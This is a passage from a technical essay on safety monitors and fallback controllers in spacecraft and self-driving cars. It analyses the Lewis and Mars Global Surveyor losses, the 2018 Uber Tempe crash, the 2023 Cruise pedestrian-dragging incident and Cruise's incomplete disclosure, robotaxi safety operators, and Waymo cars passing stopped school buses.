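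Prioritizing one constraint over the other does little to help M, because both prevent collisions. If avoiding L takes priority, M accelerates into R. If the monitor can relax both constraints at the same penalty, the best compromise is zero thrust, and both neighbours hit M.

*AI-Augmented Model Predictive Control for Safe and Adaptive Rendezvous and Proximity Operations* (2026) also uses slack variables, in keep-out constraints that separate one manoeuvring spacecraft from another. The slack can relax these constraints when the geometry is highly adversarial or the spacecraft has too little thrust, so they offer the least protection in the situations where a collision is hardest to avoid.

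In *Run Time Assured Reinforcement Learning for Six Degree-of-Freedom Spacecraft Inspection*, Dunlap, Bennett and colleagues (2024) combine nine constraints on movement, attitude, temperature and power, and advise designers to avoid creating constraints that conflict. They also write that a constraint that must never be violated should have a slack weight of zero. But a weight of zero in their formula removes the penalty for violations, so an engineer who entered it would disable the constraint. They presumably mean that such a constraint should have no slack variable.

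The interface that Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues describe also lets operators rank constraints, change the limits and turn individual constraints off. This flexibility makes sense because a battery limit that suits one mission may ruin another. But the system does not monitor a constraint that has been turned off. The team also left it to a later study to find out whether experienced operators would understand what the filter was doing.

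### False alarms add up

Even constraints that never conflict have a cost. Suppose that a spacecraft has 200 independent monitors, each of which trips falsely once in 10,000 hours on average. The probability of at least one false trip in a given hour is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)²⁰⁰ ≈ 2 per cent

Although each monitor has only about one false trip in 14 months, together they produce one about every 50 hours. That might be tolerable on a one-hour test flight, but a spacecraft that operates all year would have about 175 false trips. Reducing this to one a year would require each monitor to run for 200 years between false trips.

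Monitors that share a sensor are not independent, so one bad reading may set off several of them at once. This would mean fewer separate interruptions than calculated, though each would be harder to diagnose. The effect of a false alarm also depends on the type of intervention. In a filter, it may cause a brief, unnecessary burst of thrust, whereas a false trip can stop the mission until someone on the ground has found the cause.

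Engineers can make false trips rarer by widening the limits or waiting longer before acting, but the monitor then misses more real dangers. They can also leave the monitor out, just as F-16 pilots might switch off a system that pulled up needlessly. Designers of the Japanese space observatory Hitomi chose not to have it enter safe mode automatically when its software had rejected star-tracker readings for a long time. According to Spaceflight101's *Cutting Corners & Lack of Operational Protocols doomed Japan’s Hitomi Observatory*, they wanted to avoid unnecessary interruptions and relied on the ground team to step in. The software rejected the star tracker because its readings differed from the spacecraft's estimate of its attitude by more than one degree. The designers had not foreseen that a large, persistent error in the measured rotation could make the estimate wrong.

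### When safe mode is not safe

A spacecraft can also respond to many different faults by entering safe mode, in which it stops its normal work, charges its batteries from its solar panels and tries to contact the ground. Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues call this a "rudimentary form" of run-time assurance. It gives people time to find the fault. But safe mode is a backup controller, so it protects the spacecraft only if it is safe itself.

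NASA's Lewis spacecraft, launched in August 1997, was lost because its safe mode did not keep it safe. The specification required safe mode to keep the solar panels facing the Sun for at least 72 hours without help from the ground. NASA's *Lewis Spacecraft Mission Failure Investigation Board Final Report* (1998) explains that the spacecraft relied on a single gyroscope, which could not measure rotation about the axis pointing at the Sun. A small imbalance, perhaps in the thrusters, started an undetected spin about that axis. Spin about this axis is unstable, so it began to turn into rotation about another axis, and the thrusters fired repeatedly to stop that rotation.

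A separate check then shut down the thrusters because they were firing too often, and did the same to the second set. Such a check is reasonable, since a faulty thruster can waste fuel or spin a spacecraft, but safe mode could not work without thrusters. The panels turned almost edge-on to the Sun and the battery drained. The operators had left the spacecraft untended for 12 hours, relying on a simulation that had shown safe mode to be stable but had not included a thruster imbalance.

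In November 2006, Mars Global Surveyor turned to an angle that exposed one of its batteries to direct sunlight. The battery overheated, and both batteries eventually ran down. NASA's *Report Reveals Likely Causes of Mars Spacecraft Loss* notes that the spacecraft's programmed safety response did not check whether the orientation was thermally safe. The antenna was also pointing the wrong way, so the spacecraft could not report its condition. The review board recommended checking the contingency modes of other spacecraft for the risk of overheating.

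Entering safe mode repeatedly can be dangerous too. In 1998, errors in new command sequences kept sending the solar observatory SOHO into its emergency mode. According to ASK Magazine's *Million Mile Rescue* (2013), SOHO's attitude became steadily less stable until controllers lost contact.

Safe mode also doesn't protect a spacecraft from colliding with another one nearby, because charging the batteries and calling the ground does not stop it from drifting. The inspection study's constraints on drifting would help, since they keep each deputy on a path that stays clear of the others even without thrust. But the study checked those paths for only 500 seconds (about eight minutes), whereas the operators of Lewis were away for 12 hours.

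## The human safety operator in the 2018 Uber crash

The Lewis spacecraft failed while its operators were away, but the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018 had a safety operator in the driver's seat, who was looking down towards a phone. The car's software could not reliably predict that someone would cross the road away from a crosswalk, and its designers had barred it from braking hard in some emergencies. Uber relied on the operator to intervene in both situations.

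The pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, was pushing a bicycle across a multilane road. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own automated driving system, which did all the driving on routes the company had mapped. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the collision from the car's data and cameras.

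### The last six seconds

The timeline comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Lidar is a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

| Seconds before impact | Automated driving system | Operator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About 6 | | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; the software classifies her as a vehicle, not in the car's path | |
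| 5.2 | Lidar detects an unknown object; predicted to stay still | |
| 4.2 | Vehicle; predicted to stay still | |
| 3.9 | Vehicle; predicted to continue along the next lane | |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | |
| 2.6 | Bicycle; predicted to stay still | |
| 2.5 | Bicycle; predicted to continue along the next lane | |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it | |
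| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path; a one-second suppression of braking begins | |
| About 1 | | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Suppression ends; an alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown | |
| 0.02 | | Starts to steer left |
| 0 | Impact at about 39 mph | |
| 0.7 after impact | | Brakes |

The sensors detected Herzberg in plenty of time, but the software repeatedly predicted the wrong path for her. It based each prediction on the object's earlier positions and on a typical goal for its class, which for a vehicle was usually to continue along its lane. Whenever the classification changed, the software disregarded the earlier positions. An unknown object had no goal, so the software predicted that it would stay where it was.

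The software also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict that they would cross, but only if it kept classifying them as pedestrians, and it never classified Herzberg as one. Judging by the lane widths, she walked about 30 feet between first detection and impact, at roughly five feet per second. A straight line through two of her earlier positions would have led into the car's lane.

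Uber knew about this hazard. It trained operators on a closed course with motorised dummies that imitated jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they routinely met real jaywalkers during tests. Avoiding them was therefore much like the soft safety constraints in Have Leash.

### A second without braking

Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (0.71 g), or increasing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. It then suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The operator could take over during that second, but she got no alert when it began.

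After the delay, the software was designed to brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually, even if braking harder would make the impact less severe.

The delay made the collision impossible to prevent by braking. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 73 feet from Herzberg and travelling at 43 mph. The deceleration needed to stop within a distance d from a speed v is

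a = v²/2d

which gives about 0.85 g. This exceeded the software's limit, but police tests showed that the car could manage 0.92 g on that road. If the brakes had reached full force at once, the car would have stopped about five feet short of her. One second later, only about 12 feet remained, and stopping would have required nearly 5 g.

Auto GCAS also delays its intervention, but only while a recovery is still possible. At 43 mph, the car traveled about 63 feet during Uber's one-second delay, almost its entire stopping distance.

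Removing the delay alone would have helped only a little. Under the limit on how quickly braking could increase, the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach 0.71 g, but only 1.2 seconds remained before impact. Braking for that long within these limits would have reduced the impact speed to roughly 35 mph. Uber later quadrupled the permitted rate of increase. Under the new limit, the same 1.2 seconds of braking would have reduced the impact speed to roughly 23 mph.

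### The factory brakes that Uber switched off

The Volvo came with collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. In run-time assurance terms, these were a safety monitor and a backup controller, developed separately from Uber's software. The car deactivated them whenever Uber's system was driving.

Volvo and Uber gave two reasons for disabling Volvo's automatic emergency braking while Uber's system was driving. Their radars used the same frequencies and were likely to misread each other's signals. The car's brake module also could not prioritize one system over the other if both sent it a braking command.

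Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. To avoid hitting her, the braking only had to slow the car enough for her to walk clear. But the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and Volvo specified pedestrian protection only up to 43 mph, slightly below the car's speed when the braking would have begun. A closed-course test by Thatcham Research in the United Kingdom is stronger evidence. A standard XC90 at the crash speed either avoided a dummy with a bicycle or slowed substantially before hitting it.

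The factory system would also have warned the operator 2.5 seconds before impact. She would have had to look up and brake within about 1.3 seconds to stop before hitting Herzberg.

Uber's reasons were real engineering problems, but the company solved both within nine months of the crash by changing its radar frequency and working with Volvo on rules for priority. Until then, as the NTSB concluded, Uber had removed a layer of protection without fully replacing it.

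### What the operator had to do

Uber asked its operators to watch both the road and the automated system. They had to hold their hands above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake pedal, take over in emergencies, and record unusual events on a tablet in the centre of the dashboard.

Until the autumn of 2017, two people had shared this work, one watching the road and the other recording events. Uber then introduced the simpler tablet for recording and gave both jobs to one person, which let it put more test cars on the road. The lone operator now had to look away from the road to record events. Fortune (2019) notes that other companies, such as Cruise, used two people.

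The operator in Tempe had completed this 11.2-mile route 73 times in automated mode. On the night of the crash, she was looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads. In roughly the three minutes before the crash, she looked there 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds. Earlier in the trip, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break.

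The operator told investigators that she had been using the tablet just before the crash and that her personal phone was in her purse. The tablet's records showed no interaction at that time, and the inward-facing camera had recorded her putting a phone in the console before the drive. Records from a streaming service showed that her account had played a television programme throughout the trip.

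### How much time an attentive person had

Herzberg was visible throughout the last 5.6 seconds, but at first the car was leaving a long curve, where drivers tend to look along their own lane. It reached the straight section 3.9 seconds before impact, 243 feet from the collision point. The NTSB calculated that a driver would have stopped in time by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of that moment, or within 3.5 seconds of the first radar detection.

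These limits are probably too strict. They match the time to impact minus the 2.1 seconds of full braking, but the car would have taken longer to reach Herzberg while braking. A full stop from 45 mph takes about 73 feet, which leaves 170 of the 243 feet, or about 2.6 seconds at 45 mph, for the driver to notice her and react. A driver who needed 2.5 seconds to act, like the alert pilot in the F-16 time budget, would have stopped just in time.

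A safety operator must also judge whether the car will brake by itself. To stop comfortably, at 0.3 g, the car would have had to start braking about 0.3 seconds after it left the curve. An operator who waited that long before starting to react would have braked after 2.8 seconds and reached Herzberg's position at about 20 mph, about half the actual impact speed. Waiting a third of a second for the car to brake by itself could therefore have turned a stop into a collision. Taking over earlier would avoid this risk but interrupt more tests. A person supervising an F-16's dive faces the same trade-off.

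### How Uber supervised its operators

Uber prohibited phone use and could dismiss an operator for it. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and usually only after someone reported a possible infraction. Between April 2017 and February 2018, these checks identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rule. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the others.

This record should have prompted regular checks, because it showed that operators used their phones and that the cameras could reveal it. The investigation found no sign that anyone had reviewed recordings of the Tempe operator before the crash. She had no disciplinary record and had received a performance award in late 2017 for professionalism, collaboration and initiative.

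A record without incidents is poor evidence that an operator pays attention, because someone who looks away a third of the time may still notice most hazards, and most trips present no hazard that the automation fails to handle. Uber could have measured attention directly from its recordings. In the last three minutes of the Tempe trip, the operator looked down about once every eight seconds, so even a short sample would have revealed the problem.

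### Probable cause and changes

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and the impaired pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk. Toxicology tests had found methamphetamine in the blood of the pedestrian, Herzberg.

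Naming the operator's distraction as the cause is hard to reconcile with the agency's own judgement that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures. If a lapse is predictable, the people designing the test should prevent it. The recommendations are consistent with this, since all six went to organisations: federal and state authorities, an association of motor vehicle administrators, and Uber.

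Uber resumed testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. The software could now predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk, and it kept an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object. Uber also stopped suppressing emergency braking, let the system brake to reduce the severity of an unavoidable impact, and left Volvo's emergency braking active. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. The result is encouraging, but the engineers already knew which scenario the software had to handle.

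Two people again rode in each car. If each looked away 34 per cent of the time, independently of the other, both would be looking away about 12 per cent of the time. Their lapses may not be independent, since they can distract each other or each rely on the other to watch. The second person also still had to record events.

A new camera system sounded a chime when the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor. In Tempe, a chime after three seconds would have left the operator just under two seconds to start braking, and one after five seconds would have come too late. The reports could have helped much earlier, because a three-second threshold would have produced seven of them in the last three minutes before the crash alone.

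The lower speed limit gives operators more time to react even if their attention does not improve. At 25 mph, a car under full braking stops in about 23 feet. From the same 243 feet, an operator would have about six seconds to notice and react, instead of 2.6.

### Whether people can stay attentive

Researchers call inadequate monitoring of a system that usually works "automation complacency." The NTSB cites evidence of it from experiments on simulated industrial monitoring and studies of air traffic control. People are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare. Improving the software can therefore make the human operator a less reliable backup, and the few failures that remain may be the ones the operator is least ready to handle.

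More recent research also links driving automation to fatigue and inattention. *Fatigue and mental underload further pronounced in L3 conditionally automated driving* (2024), a test-track experiment using recordings of brain activity, reports that both were more pronounced in Level 3 driving, in which the car drives itself but a person must take over on request. *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026), a driving-simulator study, cites evidence that drivers pay less attention to the road even with simpler assistance systems. Fatigue and inattention are reasons to expect slower takeovers, but they do not establish how many seconds a trained safety operator would need.

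The Tempe crash is also weak evidence about how well people monitor an automated system when they are trying to watch it. The operator started streaming the programme at 9:16 p.m., a few minutes before the car entered a public road, so the monotony of that trip did not cause the distraction, although months of uneventful trips may have encouraged it. The safety pilots on the X-62A watched short, varied tests, which should make it easier to stay alert than on the 74th run of the same loop.

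### What the crash records show

Uber's earlier record supports the use of safety operators, although it does not show how often an operator had to intervene to prevent a crash. Its cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. Across all its test sites, they had been involved in 37 other crashes and incidents in automated mode since September 2016. Another vehicle struck the test car in 33 of these. The test car struck something in only two, and in one of those the operator had swerved to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car.

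Espeland (2026) gives a broader view in *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)*, an analysis of 1,437 light-vehicle crashes between July 2021 and June 2025. The analysis comes from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. Automated driving was active at some point in the 30 seconds before each crash.

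In about two-thirds of the crashes with a safety driver on board, the automated system was still driving at impact. This does not mean that all those drivers were inattentive, because often they could have done little. In the two most common types of crash after rear-end collisions, sideswipes and reversing crashes, the results were:

| | Crashes | Automated vehicle struck the other |
| --- | --- | --- |
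| No safety driver | 410 | 13 (3%) |
| Safety driver, system still driving | 49 | 2 (4%) |
| Safety driver had intentionally taken over | 32 | 10 (31%) |

In crashes that followed a safety driver's takeover, the vehicle was much more likely to be the striking party. Some takeovers may have caused the collision, as when a driver swerves into another lane. Drivers may also have taken over mainly when their vehicle was about to hit something, in which case the takeover was reasonable but too late. The counts cannot distinguish between these explanations. They also exclude takeovers that prevented a crash, and without mileage they cannot show whether safety drivers lower the crash rate.

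A more recent example is the federal investigation of Avride, whose robotaxis carry Uber passengers in Dallas. NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS) conflict avoidance, driving behavior competence and assertiveness* (2026) describes 16 crashes, one with an alleged minor injury. The cars changed lanes into other vehicles, failed to slow for stopped ones and hit stationary objects. An operator was in the driver's seat every time, but *Avride under investigation for self-driving taxi crashes* (Jones, 2026) reports that only one account mentioned the operator trying to intervene.

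*Avride Autonomous Vehicle Crashes Investigated by Feds* reports Avride's reply that most of the crashes happened at low speed and that other road users triggered many of them. That may excuse some of the operators, but it poorly explains collisions with stationary objects. In August 2026 Avride recalled its software. Its filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059*, describes inaccurate sideways manoeuvres that the system might make "with high confidence". A low-confidence alert would not warn an operator about such a manoeuvre, so the operator would have to recognise the error from the car's movement, perhaps when it was already entering another lane.

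### On-board monitors in 2026

Robotaxi companies now use on-board operators mainly as a temporary step towards driverless service. Motional's cars began carrying Uber passengers in Las Vegas with a person behind the wheel in March 2026, and the companies announced driverless rides on 2 December, according to The Straits Times' *Uber, Hyundai-backed Motional remove safety drivers from Vegas robotaxis*. Passengers can still contact support staff, but this does not replace having an operator in the car who is ready to brake.

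Infobae's *Uber empezó a probar robotaxis sin nadie al volante* (2026) reports that Uber, Nuro and Lucid have begun tests without operators in four cities in the San Francisco Bay Area, while their cars in Houston still have a person at the wheel. Using operators in only some cities is sensible if local experience shows which hazards the software can handle, though a new city may contain hazards that nobody has listed.

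In January 2026 Tesla announced rides in Austin with no monitor in the car, but *The Tesla Robotaxis Roaming Austin ‘Without Safety Monitors’* (Hurd, 2026) reports that monitors were following in separate cars. A monitor in a following car can watch the robotaxi's behaviour but cannot reach its brake pedal, and may have a worse view of a pedestrian ahead of it. By August the fleet appeared to be operating without supervision, according to *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026). In September Tesla began carrying passengers in the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel. *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla’s Cybercab rollout* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that NHTSA was in contact with the company about the rollout.

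Before removing its operators, Nuro tested empty cars on a closed course in Las Vegas, according to Infobae, in scenarios that included crossing pedestrians and drivers who failed to yield. Such tests can show whether the software handles the hazard that Uber left to its operator, but they cannot cover hazards that nobody thought to stage, and the new cars have no one on board to watch for those.

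## How a Cruise robotaxi's fallback manoeuvre dragged a pedestrian

On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and stopped with her underneath it. Nobody was on board. The software then began a fallback, a manoeuvre meant to leave a car in a safer place after a crash or a fault. The car pulled forward and dragged her 20 feet.

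A fallback is a road vehicle's backup controller, much as safe mode is a spacecraft's.

### From the crosswalk to the final stop

Cruise (2024) published an investigation it had commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical annex by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Most of the figures here come from the annex.

At 9:29 p.m. the empty robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light. After the light turned green, the pedestrian entered the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against her signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan's driver, who later fled, hit her without braking. The car carried her on its bonnet and roof until she fell into the robotaxi's path.

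| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event | Robotaxi's speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −7.9 | She enters the crosswalk | About 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane | About 13.5 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi starts to brake and steer right | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her | 18.6 mph |
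| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her | |
| 1.78 | It stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over | Up to 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 | A mismatch in wheel speeds triggers a second stop | |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest | 0 |

Exponent calculated that the robotaxi could have avoided her only if it had commanded braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact, which was the moment she landed, and concluded that the collision may have been unavoidable. Philip Koopman, who studies autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, stresses in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) that an immediate response would have prevented it. He is right about the physics, but any real system needs some time to react.

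His criticism of the car's earlier behaviour is more persuasive. The robotaxi accelerated the whole time she was crossing its lane, because its software predicted that she would be gone by the time the car arrived. California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. If the car had held its 13.5 mph after she left its lane, it would have been about 43 feet away when she landed, by a rough calculation from the speeds in the table. Braking at 0.5 g, it would have needed 12 of those feet to stop, which would have left about a second and a half to react, compared with the half second the software took.

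### How the software chose to pull over

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. As in the accidents that STPA looks for, the harm came from components that worked as their designers intended but had the wrong information. After the impact, the software went through these steps:

1. It compared its sensor readings with a threshold and correctly detected a collision.
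2. It sorted the object it had hit into one of two groups: motor vehicles and other large objects, or vulnerable road users and other small objects. Anything unclassified went into the second group, so the software treated her as a possible person even though it no longer recognised her as one.
3. It determined the side of the impact from the object's tracked position just before contact. She lay so close to the car that the lidar sensors could see only one raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car, when she was in front of it.
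4. It chose a response. A frontal impact would have led to an emergency stop. A side impact counted as less severe and led to an "outermost lane stop", in which the car moves out of active traffic.
5. It checked whether the car was already in an acceptable place. The car was in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but its map had the edge of that lane in the wrong position.

The car began to move again a twentieth of a second after stopping. Exponent names the car's misclassification of the collision as a side impact as the root cause of this movement, and the map error as a contributing factor. With a correct map, the misclassification would have done no further harm at this spot. In an inner lane, it could have set the car moving even if the map had been correct.

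The software had other evidence that it did not use. Nearly two seconds before the Nissan hit the pedestrian, their predicted paths were consistent with a collision, but the software planned the robotaxi's path without considering that two other road users might hit each other. After that collision, it tracked her only intermittently and then lost her. Her feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera from the robotaxi's impact with her until its final stop. The software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them.

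The wheel readings were also evidence that she was under the car. The anti-lock brakes activated as the front wheel ran over her, and two seconds into the pullover that wheel spun because her body was resisting the car's motion. A pothole or a slippery road could explain either reading alone, but the readings were much stronger evidence because the car had just hit a possible person and lost track of her. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and not driven on without investigating.

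The dragging ended when a check for malfunctions detected a difference in wheel speeds, which put the car into a "degraded state" and made it stop. Otherwise the pullover might have continued for up to 100 feet. The stop took three seconds, although the car never exceeded 7.7 mph during the manoeuvre and could have stopped from that speed in 0.7 seconds by braking at 0.5 g. Koopman explains that this degraded state called for gradual slowing. Gradual slowing is appropriate for a car with a faulty wheel sensor, but not for one with a person trapped underneath.

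### The constraint missing from the fallback

Engineers call the goal of such a manoeuvre a minimal risk condition. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) defines it as a low-risk condition that a vehicle resorts to when its driving system fails or a human driver does not take over when asked. As Koopman points out, the industry's definition requires only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. Neither definition requires the lowest possible risk for everyone nearby.

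Pulling over is often a good choice for the failures these definitions anticipate. A car that has lost a sensor on an open road is safer at the kerb than in a traffic lane. But after a collision, the fallback must not move the car while a person may be underneath it or touching it.

The software satisfied that constraint only indirectly, by responding to frontal impacts with an emergency stop. Once it had chosen the wrong response, it needed a separate check to block the movement, and Exponent's published findings don't describe one. A better monitor for the road ahead would not have provided this check, because the dangerous command came from the fallback.

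Auto GCAS follows a "do no harm" rule and stays inactive when it lacks reliable data, whereas Cruise's software started a manoeuvre when it had lost track of the person the car had hit.

### Stopping in place or pulling over

A car that stays stopped in a traffic lane may cause another collision, and it can block an ambulance or a fire engine. San Francisco's emergency services had complained dozens of times about robotaxis obstructing roads and emergency scenes. Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, suggests that this criticism may have led Cruise to make its cars pull over immediately. Quinn Emanuel's report doesn't confirm this, and gives no reason for pulling over other than to reach a minimal risk condition.

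Pulling over reduces these dangers but requires much more information. The software must determine where the lane ends, whether the steering and brakes still work, and whether anyone is in the way. A crash can damage sensors, throw people into their blind spots and leave the car's stored data about the scene out of date. Stopping in place requires none of this information and gives a person time to examine the scene.

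Pulling over in San Francisco could achieve almost nothing, because the robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, with a bicycle lane behind flexible posts on its right and the stopped Nissan on its left. After moving 20 feet, it was still blocking traffic.

Waiting for remote assistance would probably have taken only a few seconds. Cruise's remote assistants in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over by then. They did not drive the cars or watch them continuously, and stepped in only when a car's software requested help. This car's software sent a request but did not wait for an answer. Koopman recommends that cars wait briefly for remote assistance after any detected collision, despite public pressure to clear the road.

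That recommendation is sound when the struck object may be a person, because a short, unnecessary wait does much less harm than moving a car with someone underneath it. Real cases would rarely block a lane, since this crash was the first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles of Cruise driving. False alarms would be more common, because the rule would also cover small objects that the software could not classify.

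A remote assistant is still an imperfect safeguard. The first video clip lasted only three seconds, and a person under the car might not appear in a live camera view. Koopman argues that a safety operator on board would probably have prevented the dragging. An attentive operator would have felt the bumps and known not to drive on. But an operator may not be paying attention, as happened in the Tempe crash.

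### The recall

Cruise recalled the collision detection software on all 950 of its driverless systems in November 2023. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) states that the software could cause an unwanted pullover after certain collisions, such as one with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path. The company reported that the car would have remained stationary on 2 October with the updated software.

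This is the right result for that crash, but the filing does not explain how the software now chooses its response. An update that only locates pedestrians low to the ground more accurately would fix the cause of the wrong choice in this crash but leave other causes in place. A rule that keeps the car still until someone has accounted for everyone who was struck would protect against more errors. The recall also did not address the car's acceleration towards a pedestrian in a crosswalk. NHTSA had opened a separate investigation into how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians.

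Cruise estimated from past driving data and simulations that a collision of this kind with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. One crash in about five million miles is too little evidence to test that estimate. If 950 cars each drove 100 miles a day, they would have one such collision about every 15 weeks at the highest estimated rate and one in nearly three years at the lowest.

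### The failure to disclose the dragging

Cruise's failure to fully disclose the dragging after the crash was separate from the incorrect fallback manoeuvre that caused it. Full disclosure would not have prevented any of the pedestrian's injuries.

Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 employees had learned of the dragging before Cruise met regulators on 3 October. In those meetings, Cruise's staff played or tried to play a 45-second video that showed the dragging, but did not point it out. Connection problems interrupted the video in several meetings. The DMV maintains that the footage it saw ended at the first stop. Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging, and its staff kept telling journalists that the car had stopped immediately after the impact.

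The omission also affected safety. The day after the crash, Cruise's engineers asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. The company's leaders decided against it, calling the crash an extremely rare event. The cars kept running without a driver for three more weeks, while regulators who did not know about the pullover could not properly assess its danger.

On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits because of the car's behaviour after the collision and the company's failure to disclose the pullover. Cruise paused its driverless fleet nationwide two days later. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that the chief executive resigned, nine executives lost their jobs and the company laid off 24 per cent of its staff. The pedestrian survived her severe injuries and, according to Koopman, was reportedly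 to receive a settlement of $8 million to $12 million.

The later penalties concerned disclosure:

- NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty and at least two years of closer oversight for incomplete crash reports.
- California's Public Utilities Commission fined Cruise $112,500, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*.
- In November 2024 Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, as Claims Journal (2024) reports.

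Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators, but Cruise had paid for the investigation, and the firm did not interview any regulators. The conclusion is also hard to reconcile with Cruise's later admission in the criminal case. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the company accepted responsibility for providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the federal investigation.

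GM announced on 10 December 2024 that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi work and use Cruise's technology for driver assistance in personal cars. According to S&P Global, GM cited the time and money needed to expand in an increasingly competitive market. Cruise had lost its California permits and months of operation because of the crash and its aftermath, which must have hurt its prospects, but GM's stated reasons were commercial.

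### Checking a fallback before it is needed

Cruise's staff called the crash scenario an "insane hypothetical", according to Koopman. A designer could have found the danger in the pullover without imagining that scenario. Knowing that the manoeuvre moves the car up to 100 feet, the designer could have listed where a person might be injured by that movement, such as under the car, against its side or halfway through a door. This method applies STPA's check for commands given in the wrong context to the backup controller.

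The designer would then change each input the software uses to choose a fallback, one at a time, and simulate the result. Suppose a car in an inner lane has hit someone in front of it, but the software registers a side impact. The simulated car starts to pull over and drives forward into the person. The test works regardless of how the person got there or why the software made the mistake. It shows that one wrong input can turn an emergency stop into a dangerous movement, so the pullover needs a separate condition that blocks it.

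Changing one input at a time would miss dangers that arise only from combinations of errors, such as a wrong impact side and a wrong map in the outermost lane. Testing every combination quickly requires too many tests, since 20 inputs form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, before the designer varies the road or the traffic. The method also cannot show whether information the software never uses is important, and the list of places where a person might be includes only those the designer thought of.

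Staying still, the replacement fallback, needs the same check. It would be dangerous on a railway crossing or beside a burning vehicle. It can also prolong an injury. The robotaxi came to rest with a tyre on the pedestrian's legs, and emergency responders told Cruise's remote staff to keep it still while they worked to free her.

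## Waymo robotaxis that passed stopped school buses

In 2025 and 2026, driverless cars from Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped to pick up or drop off children. Every US state forbids this. Unlike the Cruise car, they injured nobody, and Waymo reports no collisions. But they broke a rule meant to protect children who have not yet stepped into the road.

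### From an Atlanta video to a recall query

In September 2025 an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). Federal regulators opened an investigation on 17 October. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) says the car, with no operator on board, approached the right side of the bus from a side street and stopped. It then drove across the front of the bus and back along its left side, passing close to children who were getting off. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, so NHTSA thought similar incidents had likely already happened.

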